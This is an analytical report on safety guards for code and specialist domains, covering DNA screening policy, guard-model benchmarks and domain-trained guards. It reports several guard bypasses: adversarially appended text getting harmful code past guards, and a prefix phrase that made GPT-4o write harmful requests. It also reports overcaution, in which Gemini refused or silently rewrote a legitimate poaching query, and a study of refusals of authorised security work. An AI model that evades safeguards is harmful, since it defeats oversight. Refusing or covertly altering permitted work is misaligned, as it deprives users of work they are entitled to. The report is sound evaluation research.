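Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups wrote software for it in the mid-2000s. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. An executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise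 or replace the framework.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
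- Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

Suppliers used to largely vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will set the standards and verify the screening services, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also test the screeners by trying to get past them, which should give better evidence of their quality than a supplier's own assurance.

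The policy still applies only to those who take federal research money. A privately funded company can buy from a supplier that screens nothing, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little commercial reason to start screening. Two bills before Congress would go further, and NTI wants legislators to merge them. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

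Other governments are also working on screening. The European Commission has included it in its proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

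### Why exclusion suits code less well

Excluding data works best when a filter can identify the dangerous material, the model cannot reconstruct it from the remaining data, and legitimate users can do without it. Virus genomes come close to meeting these conditions. Databases label them, and leaving them out of ESM3-open's training data barely affected its predictions for other proteins. The share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues discarded shows that dangerous material is harder to separate from the rest in prose about biology.

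Computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer who wants to test the mailing-list page described earlier has to know what an attacker would type into it. Removing every explanation of SQL injection from the training data would make the model less useful to an attacker, but also worse at avoiding and repairing the flaw. The PurpCode team needed thousands of vulnerable programs to teach its model to write secure ones.

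Malicious programs also consist of ordinary parts, so ransomware can resemble backup software. A model that had never seen ransomware could still learn from harmless code how to write each part.

Defence and attack overlap in biology too, since vaccine researchers study the viruses that others might misuse. But those researchers are a fairly small group, and a developer could give them a separate, restricted model. By contrast, nearly everyone who writes software for the internet has to guard against common attacks.

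The table compares kinds of material that a developer might want to exclude.

| Material | How a filter could find it | What the model would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | The organism named in the database | Help with vaccines, antibodies and crop diseases |
| Prose about biological threats | A list of terms, then a classifier | Some ordinary biology |
| Passwords and keys in code | A trained detector, with many errors | Almost nothing |
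| Known malware | A signature scanner | Examples that help defenders recognise malware |
| Vulnerable code | A security scan of every file, which would miss many flaws | Much ordinary code |
| Explanations of attacks on software | A list of terms, which would also catch advice on defence | Much of what it needs to write secure code |

Some parts of a code collection are worth excluding from training. Secrets are the best candidate, because no honest user needs a model to know a stranger's password. The case against excluding security knowledge more broadly rests on reasoning about the nature of the material, and an experiment could still prove it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues believe their method would work for other subjects, but they tested it only on biology.

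Code also lacks a step like the manufacture of DNA, where an independent company can inspect the design before it can do harm. A user can run a program on a computer they control seconds after the model writes it. App stores and package registries check some software before they distribute it, but an attacker who wants to run a script on a stolen account doesn't need either.

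## How well do general guard models handle code and other specialist content?

Developers who want a program checked before it runs have to arrange that themselves. A general guard model is the easiest check to add because it is ready-made and can read everything that passes between the user and the model. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards in eight fields with their benchmark Poly-Guard, also called GuardSet-X.

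### How Poly-Guard works

The eight fields are social media, human resources, finance, law, education, cybersecurity, code generation and general regulation. The benchmark's rules come from more than 150 policy documents, which range from Instagram's user rules to ethics opinions from American bar associations. Language models extracted the rules and sorted them into more than 400 risk categories.

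Models with little or no safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule. The usual next step was to ask for a harmless version of each example that kept most of the wording but changed the purpose, such as to education or defence. A guard that reacts only to alarming words tends to flag both versions or neither.

The benchmark has more than 100,000 examples, but 84,412 of them concern social media and only 1,790 concern code generation. Of the code examples, 1,056 involve biased code and combine 12 settings, such as hiring and criminal justice, with 17 personal characteristics, such as age and religion. The other 734 involve insecure code and cover 35 weaknesses from standard lists.

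For each weakness, a model wrote a function with a hidden flaw. It also wrote a plain description that would lead another model to write the same function. The description could not hint at the flaw or use words such as "weak" or "secure". Kang and colleagues do not report checking that the functions contained the intended flaws.

The researchers ran every guard in its default configuration, so a guard with its own list of harms applied that list instead of the rules used to label examples as harmful. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for ten of the guards.

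| Guard | Maker | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (5B) | IBM | 85.0 | 66.8 | 87.7 | 64.0 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | IBM | 90.4 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 63.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | Nvidia | 75.4 | 52.1 | 85.6 | 63.5 |
| MDJudge 2 | OpenSafetyLab | 76.9 | 65.6 | 89.1 | 56.5 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 86.5 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Meta | 46.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
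| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | 64.1 | 46.0 | 80.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 58.5 | 56.6 | 83.5 | 39.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Meta | 49.6 | 44.2 | 81.6 | 13.8 |
| Azure Content Safety | Microsoft | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| *A guard that flags everything* | | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Among the 19 guards, the best score on code generation is 64.0, compared with 90.4 on finance and 89.1 on cybersecurity. Llama Guard 3 (8B) scores 81.6 on cybersecurity but 13.8 on code. All 19 score lower on code than a guard that flags everything would.

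That comparison depends on half of the test set being harmful, which the detailed results confirm. The recall and false positive rates for insecure code are all consistent with a set of 367 harmful and 367 harmless items. Google's ShieldGemma (2B) flagged nearly every biased-code request, harmful or not, and scored 0.66, as expected if half of the requests were harmful.

The code score is the average of four F1 scores, which measure how well a guard handles biased code and insecure code when it reads only the request and when it also reads the response. Several guards do well on biased code, with Aegis Defensive reaching 0.90. No guard scores above 0.62 on insecure code in either setting, so low code scores mostly reflect a failure to find security flaws.

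### Silence and guessing

Guards with poor F1 scores can fail in very different ways. On insecure code, seven of the 19 guards flagged almost nothing. The original Llama Guard flagged one harmful item out of 367, and the other six, including Azure Content Safety and two OpenAI moderation services, flagged nothing. Showing these guards the finished code made no difference.

Llama Guard 3 (1B) did about as well as random guessing. It flagged 46% of the requests for insecure code, 46% of the harmless requests, and almost the same share of the malware and phishing requests, so its scores are around 50 in every column of the table.

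Kang and colleagues cite this guard as evidence that a small guard can match a larger one, because it averaged an F1 of 0.485 across all fields, compared with 0.423 for the 8B guard from the same family. But the larger guard caught 71% of malware requests and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless requests.

The next table shows the results when the guards could read both the request and the code written in response. FPR is the false positive rate.

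| Guard | Biased code: recall | Biased code: FPR | Insecure code: recall | Insecure code: FPR | Insecure code: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
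| Llama Guard 4 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Granite Guardian (5B) and Llama Guard 3 (1B) have the same F1 on insecure code, but one catches about a third of the flawed programs with few false alarms, while the other flags harmless programs more often than flawed ones. Bedrock Guardrails has the highest F1 but flags 60% of harmless code, which would make it close to unusable for a programmer.

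Of the 14 guards with meaningful scores on code, 12 did better when they could read the response, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the extra context. For insecure code, though, some of the gain comes from flagging more content overall. Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.56, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.05 to 0.28.

Granite Guardian (3B), when given only the request, separated harmful from harmless better than any other guard on insecure code, with a recall of 0.43 and a false positive rate of 0.07. When it was also given the code, its recall fell to 0.22. The requests gave no hint of a flaw, so it is hard to say what the guard detected. Kang and colleagues explain how they made the harmful half of the code set but not the harmless half, so the guard may have detected a difference in style.

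A determined attacker can get past most of these guards. In one test, GPT-4o wrote text to append to harmful examples and repeatedly revised it to get them past a guard. On insecure code, this worked against five of the strongest guards 62% to 100% of the time, depending on the guard. Those percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 13 items, perhaps because the test used only examples that all five guards had caught beforehand.

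### Guards in law and other fields

General guard models also perform poorly on specialist prose. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall on law, at 86.6%, but it flagged between 87% and 100% of the harmless requests, depending on which set of legal rules they came from. Llama Guard 3 (8B) flagged harmless legal requests more often than harmful ones under all seven sets of rules.

The way the researchers wrote these requests may explain the reversal. In law and finance, they had a model reword each harmful request to seem well-intentioned and avoid openly harmful language, but they did not reword the harmless ones. A request to forge evidence could therefore sound more innocent than a harmless question about forgery, and a guard that relies on tone would rate the question as more harmful than the request.

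The best score on law, Granite Guardian (3B)'s 80.2, is for requests alone. When Kang and colleagues also gave it the replies, its recall was 6% or less under every set of legal rules. The law column in the first table therefore isn't strictly comparable with the code column, which averages tests with and without replies. Comparing code with cybersecurity is fairer because both columns include replies. A smaller problem with that comparison is that, for each of the 19 guards, the researchers report the same request results for phishing as for misuse of code interpreters, which looks like a copying error.

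Guards seem to do best on the harms their makers designed them to catch. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM's guards are strong in finance, education and human resources because IBM trained them on formal business language. Performance is also uneven on everyday content. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

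### Three possible causes

A guard may miss a harm because its rules have no category for it, which a developer could fix by writing a new rule. If the guard misses a harm because it can't interpret the content, the remedy is more training or a stronger model. A guard that checks for bad intent may also miss harm caused by an unintentional flaw, and catching that requires a tool that examines the program itself.

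Poly-Guard shows that guards can detect some kinds of harmful code. WildGuard caught 88% of biased programs but only 14% of insecure ones. Bias in a program tends to show in its words, such as a variable called `race` or `religion`, but a security flaw such as a missing length check does not.

Llama Guard 3 (8B) caught 71% of malware requests but only 6% of requests that lead to insecure code. The results don't show whether it missed the second kind because it lacked a category for them or because they showed no harmful intent. A malware request reveals a harmful purpose and fits a category that many guards have, while a request for a login page, which can lead to insecure code, does neither. Separating the two causes would require adding a rule about vulnerable code to the same guard and repeating the test.

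Evidence on scam links suggests that having a category for a type of harm does not ensure that a guard model detects it. Chen, Saba and colleagues report that the Nvidia guard that missed almost all the programs with scam links already had categories for malware and the misuse of code.

Tests that show a guard only the request use programming requests with no harmful intent by design. A guard that labels such a request "safe" is arguably right, even though the code that comes back is often flawed. Six commercial models wrote safe code only 21.8% of the time on security-sensitive tasks when the prompts didn't mention security, according to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026).

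A guard that can read code also needs to understand it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two experiments in which researchers asked models directly about vulnerabilities, so a missing category can't explain the errors. In the first, a code-trained model's F1 fell from 68% to about 3% after Ding and colleagues removed duplicated and mislabelled examples from the test. In the second, Ullah and colleagues changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six just by renaming parts of the program, and in about one in four by adding unrelated library functions.

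*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites another test, on JavaScript, in which language models missed more than 75% of real vulnerabilities when the researchers kept false alarms very low. GPT-4 is far behind the leading models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can now do. The results are more relevant to guard models, which developers keep small so they run quickly and cheaply.

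Large models seem able to write more secure code than they do by default. In the test of six commercial models, asking for secure code raised the share of safe code from 21.8% to 84.3%, and naming the weakness to avoid raised it to 95.4%. The lack of such an instruction therefore seems to be a large part of the problem for those models, though writing safe code is a different task from spotting a flaw in someone else's.

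### Amazon extends its filters to code

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, extended Bedrock Guardrails to code. According to AWS, the extension covers twelve programming languages and lets customers apply the product's existing harmful-content filters, forbidden-topic lists, and sensitive-information filters to code. Kang and colleagues tested the earlier version, so the product's score of 44.3 doesn't reflect the change.

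AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) describes content filters that check comments, string literals, and the names of variables and functions for harmful material, which they treat "in the same way as text". AWS also says Guardrails will detect intent to inject malicious code, but gives no accuracy figures.

In the examples in AWS's *Code domain support*, the content filter flags an unfinished Python function because its comment asks for films with nudity. The sensitive-information filter finds a bank account number in a request about a Java program and the name "Jeff" in a Python comment. None of the examples involves a programming flaw such as SQL injection. The extension helps a guard detect harms expressed in the words inside a program, the kind that WildGuard already recognised in biased code.

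Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can catch one kind of security flaw, because its filter for sensitive information can detect access keys and database passwords that a model has written directly into a program, according to AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. Customers can also forbid a topic such as bypassing a login system. But vulnerable code doesn't fit any of the content filter's own categories, which are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model.

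AWS admits that checks designed for short chats work poorly for code. By default, the guard examines a model's output every 50 characters, so a function of 5,000 characters needs 100 checks. In AWS's example, 15 programmers working at once exceed the service's limits and their tools stall. AWS instead recommends checking when the user's request arrives, when the code is complete, and before the assistant saves it to a file.

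This saves money and lets the guard examine a finished program. However, AWS's sample code splits each file into 1,000-character pieces and sends them to the guard separately. In the mailing-list page described earlier, the line that reads the visitor's address and the line that builds the query could end up in different pieces, and a data-flow analyser needs both.

### When values meant for text block ordinary code

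A safeguard that relies on words can also interfere with harmless programming. The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, ran into this when it tried to convert a database query from an older version of SQL to the current one. The query collected and mapped news reports about wildlife crime, and the conversion should not have changed what it did.

The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Generative Coding* describes three attempts, around the end of 2023, to have Google's Gemini Pro produce a query for finding articles about poaching. Gemini first refused, citing privacy and security risks in "themes related to poaching" and in the links to articles. On the second attempt, it responded that it could not translate code. On the third, it produced a query but replaced terms like "poaching" with generic ones and removed the article links and images, citing "safety guidelines"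 that nobody had given it.

The GDELT Project's *The Hidden Dangers Of Generative Coding (CodeGen) Guardrails* argues that the rewriting is worse than the refusals because a junior programmer might not notice it. It compares the case to a bank asking a model to update its fraud-detection program and the model mistaking the request for an attempt to commit fraud.

This evidence comes from one query and a handful of attempts, and it reflects the model's own values rather than those of a separate guard. Gemini also made many ordinary mistakes, such as inventing database functions and stopping mid-statement. It has since improved. In the later *Data Science Accelerated*, the same organisation, the GDELT Project, had Gemini write all the core code for an analysis in the same database system, though that task didn't involve poaching.

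Newer evidence shows that models are still sensitive to particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% when a request contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for comparable requests without one. Telling the models that the work was authorised did not remove the difference.

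### Newer guards

Most of the guards in Poly-Guard date from 2023 and 2024. Their successors were trained on many more examples than the original Llama Guard, which used about 14,000. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before they answer, lists 514,617 training examples for Nvidia's 2025 guard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, also from 2025.

More training on general conversation does not necessarily help a guard model with code. Over four generations, Llama Guard's average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 0.294 to 0.605, but its scores on code generation were 28.3, 51.0, 13.8 and 39.0, in order of release (using the 8B version of the third generation).

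No test published in 2026 appears to have repeated Poly-Guard's code comparison on the newer guards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) largely uses the same English tests as WildGuard, which cover general conversation. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored between 68.8 and 100 on these tests in strict mode, which treats doubtful cases as unsafe.

The closest thing to a recent test on code measures only false alarms, so a guard that never flagged any code would get a perfect score. *SkillShield* (2026), which proposes adding security instructions to a coding agent's prompt, also tried five existing defences on 731 ordinary software tasks. None of them caused a refusal on safety grounds with any of the six language models tested. This suggests that cases like GDELT's may now be rare in routine work.

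## Do guard models trained for one domain beat general ones?

Kang and colleagues found that general guards miss a lot of specialist harm, but they did not test whether specialised training would help. Three published comparisons did, in professional advice, programming courses and banking, and the specialised guard did better each time. The margins probably overstate its advantage, because in two of the three comparisons the test items come from the same source as the guard's training data. None of the three covers vulnerable code, where general guards did worst.

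### How ExpGuard learns specialist terms

ExpGuard is the guard for finance, medicine and law that Choi and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They built it on the idea that technical terms can hide a harmful purpose, as in the request to obscure "haircuts" in asset evaluations. Its specialist training data therefore begin with a list of terms, which the team compiled in four steps:

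1. Collect page titles from Wikipedia's categories for finance, healthcare and law, about 766,000 in all.
2. Use Wikidata, a companion database, to remove people, organisations and places.
3. Have GPT-4o pick out the terms that could feature in a harmful request.
4. Have three people vote on each remaining term.

This left 2,646 terms: 989 from finance, 1,012 from healthcare and 645 from law. The team then gave GPT-4o each term with a summary of its Wikipedia article and asked it to write harmful requests about the term. GPT-4o normally refuses, but it complied when the team added the words "I have an idea for a prompt:" to the instructions. For the shortest requests, the team told it to use technical language instead of openly harmful words. GPT-4o also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless requests, so that technical terms alone would not mark a request as harmful.

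One of the harmful requests is for instructions on giving a nutrient enema with a solution meant for intravenous feeding. The procedure could cause an infection or upset the patient's electrolytes, but a guard model needs some medical knowledge to recognize the danger because the request sounds like routine nursing.

Three commercial models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, labelled every item. The team kept an item only if at least two of them agreed on its harm category or agreed that it was harmless. It set aside 2,275 requests for testing, with replies to 1,188 of them. It then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the other specialist items and 36,746 general examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the test set.

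| Guard | Requests: finance | Requests: medicine | Requests: law | All requests | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis Defensive | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Azure Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

On replies, ExpGuard beats the strongest general guard, Aegis Defensive, by 5.5 points. Choi and colleagues instead emphasise its lead over WildGuard, which is 15.3 points on replies and 8.9 on requests.

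### What the domain data contribute

To find out which training data mattered, the team ran an ablation, retraining the guard with one kind of data removed each time. The public tests in the table are eight existing general safety benchmarks.

| Guard | ExpGuard's test: requests | ExpGuard's test: replies | Public tests: requests | Public tests: replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard, all training data | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
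| ExpGuard without domain data | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| ExpGuard without human-written general data | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 78.8 |

The domain training data account for 8.0 of the 8.9 points by which ExpGuard beats WildGuard on requests, but only 0.7 of the 15.3 points on replies. The other 14.6 points on replies must have another cause.

Much of the gap between WildGuard and ExpGuard comes from where each sets its threshold for calling a reply unsafe. WildGuard caught 63% of harmful replies and flagged 1% of harmless ones, while ExpGuard caught 90% and flagged 7%. Choi and colleagues also report how many harmful items each guard catches when the thresholds are set to give the same false-alarm rate.

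| Guard | Requests caught, 1% false alarms | Requests caught, 5% false alarms | Replies caught, 1% false alarms | Replies caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 86.2% | 91.3% | 64.2% | 86.6% |
| WildGuard | 67.0% | 78.2% | 64.2% | 82.0% |

On replies, the two guards tie at the stricter setting, and ExpGuard leads by less than five points at the looser one. An operator could therefore get most of ExpGuard's advantage on replies by lowering WildGuard's threshold. The figures at the stricter setting are rough because, judging from the published error rates, there were only 124 harmless legal replies, and 1% of those is about one reply. On requests, ExpGuard's lead remains large at both settings.

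Domain data may matter less for replies than for requests, because a reply often states explicitly what a request only implies. A guard may need financial training data to flag a short question about hiding a haircut, in the financial sense, but a full page of instructions for misleading investors is easier to recognise.

The choice of starting model does not explain ExpGuard's lead on requests. When the team trained ExpGuard from the Mistral model that WildGuard is built on, it scored 95.6 on requests and 89.1 on replies. The ablation that removed the domain data also shrank the training set by about a third, because the team did not replace that data with general examples. Some of the lost points could be due to the smaller set, but probably not many, since scores on the public benchmarks hardly moved.

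Those public scores also suggest that specialising did little or no harm to ExpGuard's general performance, since they were slightly higher with the domain data than without it. ExpGuard's narrow lead over WildGuard on public requests probably comes from its general data, which included about three times as much material from people and real conversations as WildGuard's.

ExpGuard's advantage shrank to a marginal lead over WildGuard when the team disguised specialist requests with four jailbreak tools. A version trained on 270 additional specialist jailbreaks did much better, but those examples were generated by one of the four tools used in the test.

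### PromptShield and the rules of a programming course

A student who asks for a complete solution to this week's homework is cheating, while a programmer who asks for the same code at work is not. PromptShield, a guard for university programming courses, has to apply this kind of rule. Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGuard*, describe the guard and its dataset, also called CodeGuard, which has no connection with the CodeGuard+ benchmark. PromptShield sorts each request into one of three classes:

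- **Irrelevant**: the request has nothing to do with the course, such as a question about the next World Cup.
- **Relevant and safe**: the student wants an explanation, a short example or partial help.
- **Relevant and unsafe**: the student wants full answers to graded work, code that does damage, or help in breaking the institution's rules.

The researchers read the rules on academic integrity and ethics in 18 course syllabuses from 12 universities and listed 20 kinds of unsafe request. Four are forms of cheating, such as asking for code to upload to an automatic grader or for a script that reveals an exam's hidden tests. Others include ransomware, software piracy and the theft of personal data.

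PromptShield has 125 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for many of the guards described so far, and took 37 minutes to train on one graphics processor. On 1,000 test requests, it reached an F1 of 0.93. The best general system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.64, followed by GPT-4o at 0.62, Llama Guard at 0.60 and Nvidia's NeMo guard at 0.57.

General guards are at a disadvantage in this test because they have no category for cheating. Most also give only two labels, so they cannot separate irrelevant requests from safe ones. Suppose a two-label guard identified every unsafe request correctly and called all the others relevant and safe. Its F1 would be 1 for the unsafe class, 0.68 for the safe class and 0 for the irrelevant class, an average of 0.56. Llama Guard's reported 0.60 is higher, so Raihan and colleagues must have converted its labels or averaged the scores in some other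 way, but they do not explain how.

Claude and GPT-4o did not have this handicap, because the researchers gave them definitions of all three classes and an example of each. Some of their errors may reflect problems in the dataset. A third of its "safe" requests come from a collection of assignments written by instructors. A student who pasted one of these into a chatbot would be asking for a full solution, which the definitions forbid if the work is graded. A model that followed the definitions strictly could therefore lose points for labeling such a request unsafe. Both models are also well behind the leading ones of 2026.

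A bigger problem is that each class of request comes from different sources. The irrelevant requests come from three general collections, and the researchers removed any that contained programming terms. The safe requests come from three programming collections. Two language models with few restrictions, DeepSeek R1 and Dolphin 3, wrote all the unsafe ones. PromptShield could therefore do well by learning to recognize the sources rather than the course rules.

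In the study's own check, three computer science students reviewed the 1,000 test requests and changed only 26 labels. A program that labeled each request solely by its source would therefore have been right 97.4% of the time.

Raihan and colleagues conclude that domain specificity is indispensable. Their results do show that training on the task makes a large difference, since PromptShield's starting model, RoBERTa, scored 0.23 before it. But they did not train the same model on general safety data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from domain data in particular and how much would have come from any suitable data. A classifier that only counts words, trained on the same 6,000 requests, would have been another useful control. If it had also scored around 0.9, the test would be too easy to be good evidence about either kind of guard.

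### Fence and real banking queries

The third comparison avoids part of this problem by testing on real queries. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built small guards for two applications at JPMorgan Chase. The first, a search engine for financial reports, needed protection from prompt injection. The second, a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product, should refuse to discuss anything else.

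A company usually has plenty of ordinary queries in its logs but few that break its rules, so the team had a language model write the missing ones:

1. The generator, a language model, receives real harmless queries and a description of the rule, and writes queries that break it.
2. A second model sees a real query beside an invented one, guesses which is real and explains why.
3. A third model uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch looks more realistic.

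The cycle stops when further changes bring little improvement or the process reaches a set limit. The team then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on equal numbers of real harmless queries and invented harmful ones. The prompt injection guard needed 1,000 training examples and the off-topic guard only 500.

The test sets contain only real queries labelled by people, with 581 for prompt injection and 200 for the off-topic rule. The table compares the trained guard with GPT-5.2, which received written instructions instead of training. It uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

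| Guard | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Prompt injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B), trained with Fence | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 (1B), untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| *A guard that flags nothing* | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The result for prompt injection is strong, but the off-topic guard is much weaker. Its accuracy is slightly below that of a guard that flags nothing. Its scores imply that it caught a little under half of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones. It still does better than GPT-5.2, but a bank would hesitate to rely on it.

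Training on realistic examples seems to matter most when the rule is subtle. Gemma trained on queries that the generator wrote in a single pass, without feedback, had a macro F1 of 0.86 for prompt injection, not far below the full method. For the off-topic rule it had 0.45, hardly better than with no training.

Lakara and colleagues say their guards also cost less than a large model, but they give no prices or response times. The claim is plausible because they trained the guards on a single Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor. A company would still pay to run its own model, so the saving would depend on how many queries it handles.

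This comparison used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, and included no general guard model. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. Fence shows that a small trained model can enforce a company's own rules better than a large model without that training, but it does not show how Llama Guard or WildGuard would have done on the same queries.

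### When training and test items share a source

One objection to both ExpGuard and PromptShield is that their training and test items come from the same pipeline. A model prompted to write harmful requests may favour certain phrases, lengths or subjects. If the test items share those patterns, a guard can score well by recognising them, which would not help it classify requests from real users.

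In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of language models. In the usual test, the classifier trains on part of every dataset and is scored on the rest. Fomin compared this with a stricter test that leaves one whole dataset out of training and scores the classifier only on that dataset.

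AUC measures the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.996 in the usual test, where the classifier had trained on data from the same sources, and 0.912 in the strict test, where it hadn't. The classifier therefore put 0.4% of such pairs in the wrong order in the usual test and 8.8% in the strict one. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

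A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the dataset is a powerful shortcut when it contains only one kind of prompt, as 11 in the test did. But the drop was also large for datasets that mixed the two kinds, so one-sided datasets don't fully explain it. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, and none closed the gap.

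These figures show that the effect can be as large as some of the gains at issue. They can't simply be subtracted from ExpGuard's or PromptShield's scores, because AUC and F1 are different measures and the guards are a different kind of classifier. PromptShield seems especially likely to be affected, since no two of its classes share a source.

The evidence for ExpGuard is mixed. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6 on the team's own test requests, better than every general guard, but 77.9 on public ones. It scored 3.7 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter version on the team's test and 7.8 points lower on the public requests. Choi and colleagues take the small model's success as a sign of good training data, but it could also have scored well because the team's test is easy for any model trained on similar items.

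But another experiment suggests that ExpGuard learned more than the style of the model that wrote its harmful training replies. When the team used a larger model to write those replies, ExpGuard's score on its own test replies rose from 92.7 to 94.5. If it had learned only the first model's style, its score should have fallen, assuming the test replies stayed the same. However, its average on public tests fell from 78.5 to 74.3. Choi and colleagues think this is because the public tests contain replies from older models, which the original training replies resembled. If so, style does affect how well a guard scores.

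The same three commercial models labelled ExpGuard's training data and its test set, so the guard was trained to match their labels and then scored on how well it matched them. Experts checked only the finance part of the test. Three bank employees, including some who co-wrote the paper, reviewed those items and agreed closely with the models. But they could see the models' labels while they worked, which may have influenced their own.

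Choi and colleagues infer that the labels for medicine and law are reliable too, but their figures make this doubtful for medicine. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance requests but for only 50% of the healthcare ones. The bank staff also marked a request as unsafe only if it clearly sought something illegal. That rule suits fraud, but dangerous medical advice is often legal, so the request about the nutrient enema would probably count as safe.

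### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would train a general guard and a specialised one from the same base model, on equal amounts of data. It would test both on items that neither guard's developers had produced, preferably real requests labelled by experts who could not see any model's classifications, and would report false alarms alongside F1. No comparison published so far appears to meet all these conditions.

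Collecting independent test items is hard but possible. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system for conversations about mental health. Its developers tested the classifiers on two public, human-labelled datasets from outside the project. Licensed psychologists also labelled whole conversations, and the developers compared the system's classifications with theirs.

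The closest to a fair comparison comes from finance. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extracted 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to detect them. They compared it with general guards including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which is the same size and from the same model family. FinGuard outperformed Qwen3Guard with 495,590 training examples, less than half as many, so a larger training set cannot explain its lead.

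Three financial experts independently labelled the test set, which has 1,020 requests with replies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and its last row is calculated from the share of harmful items.

| Guard | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
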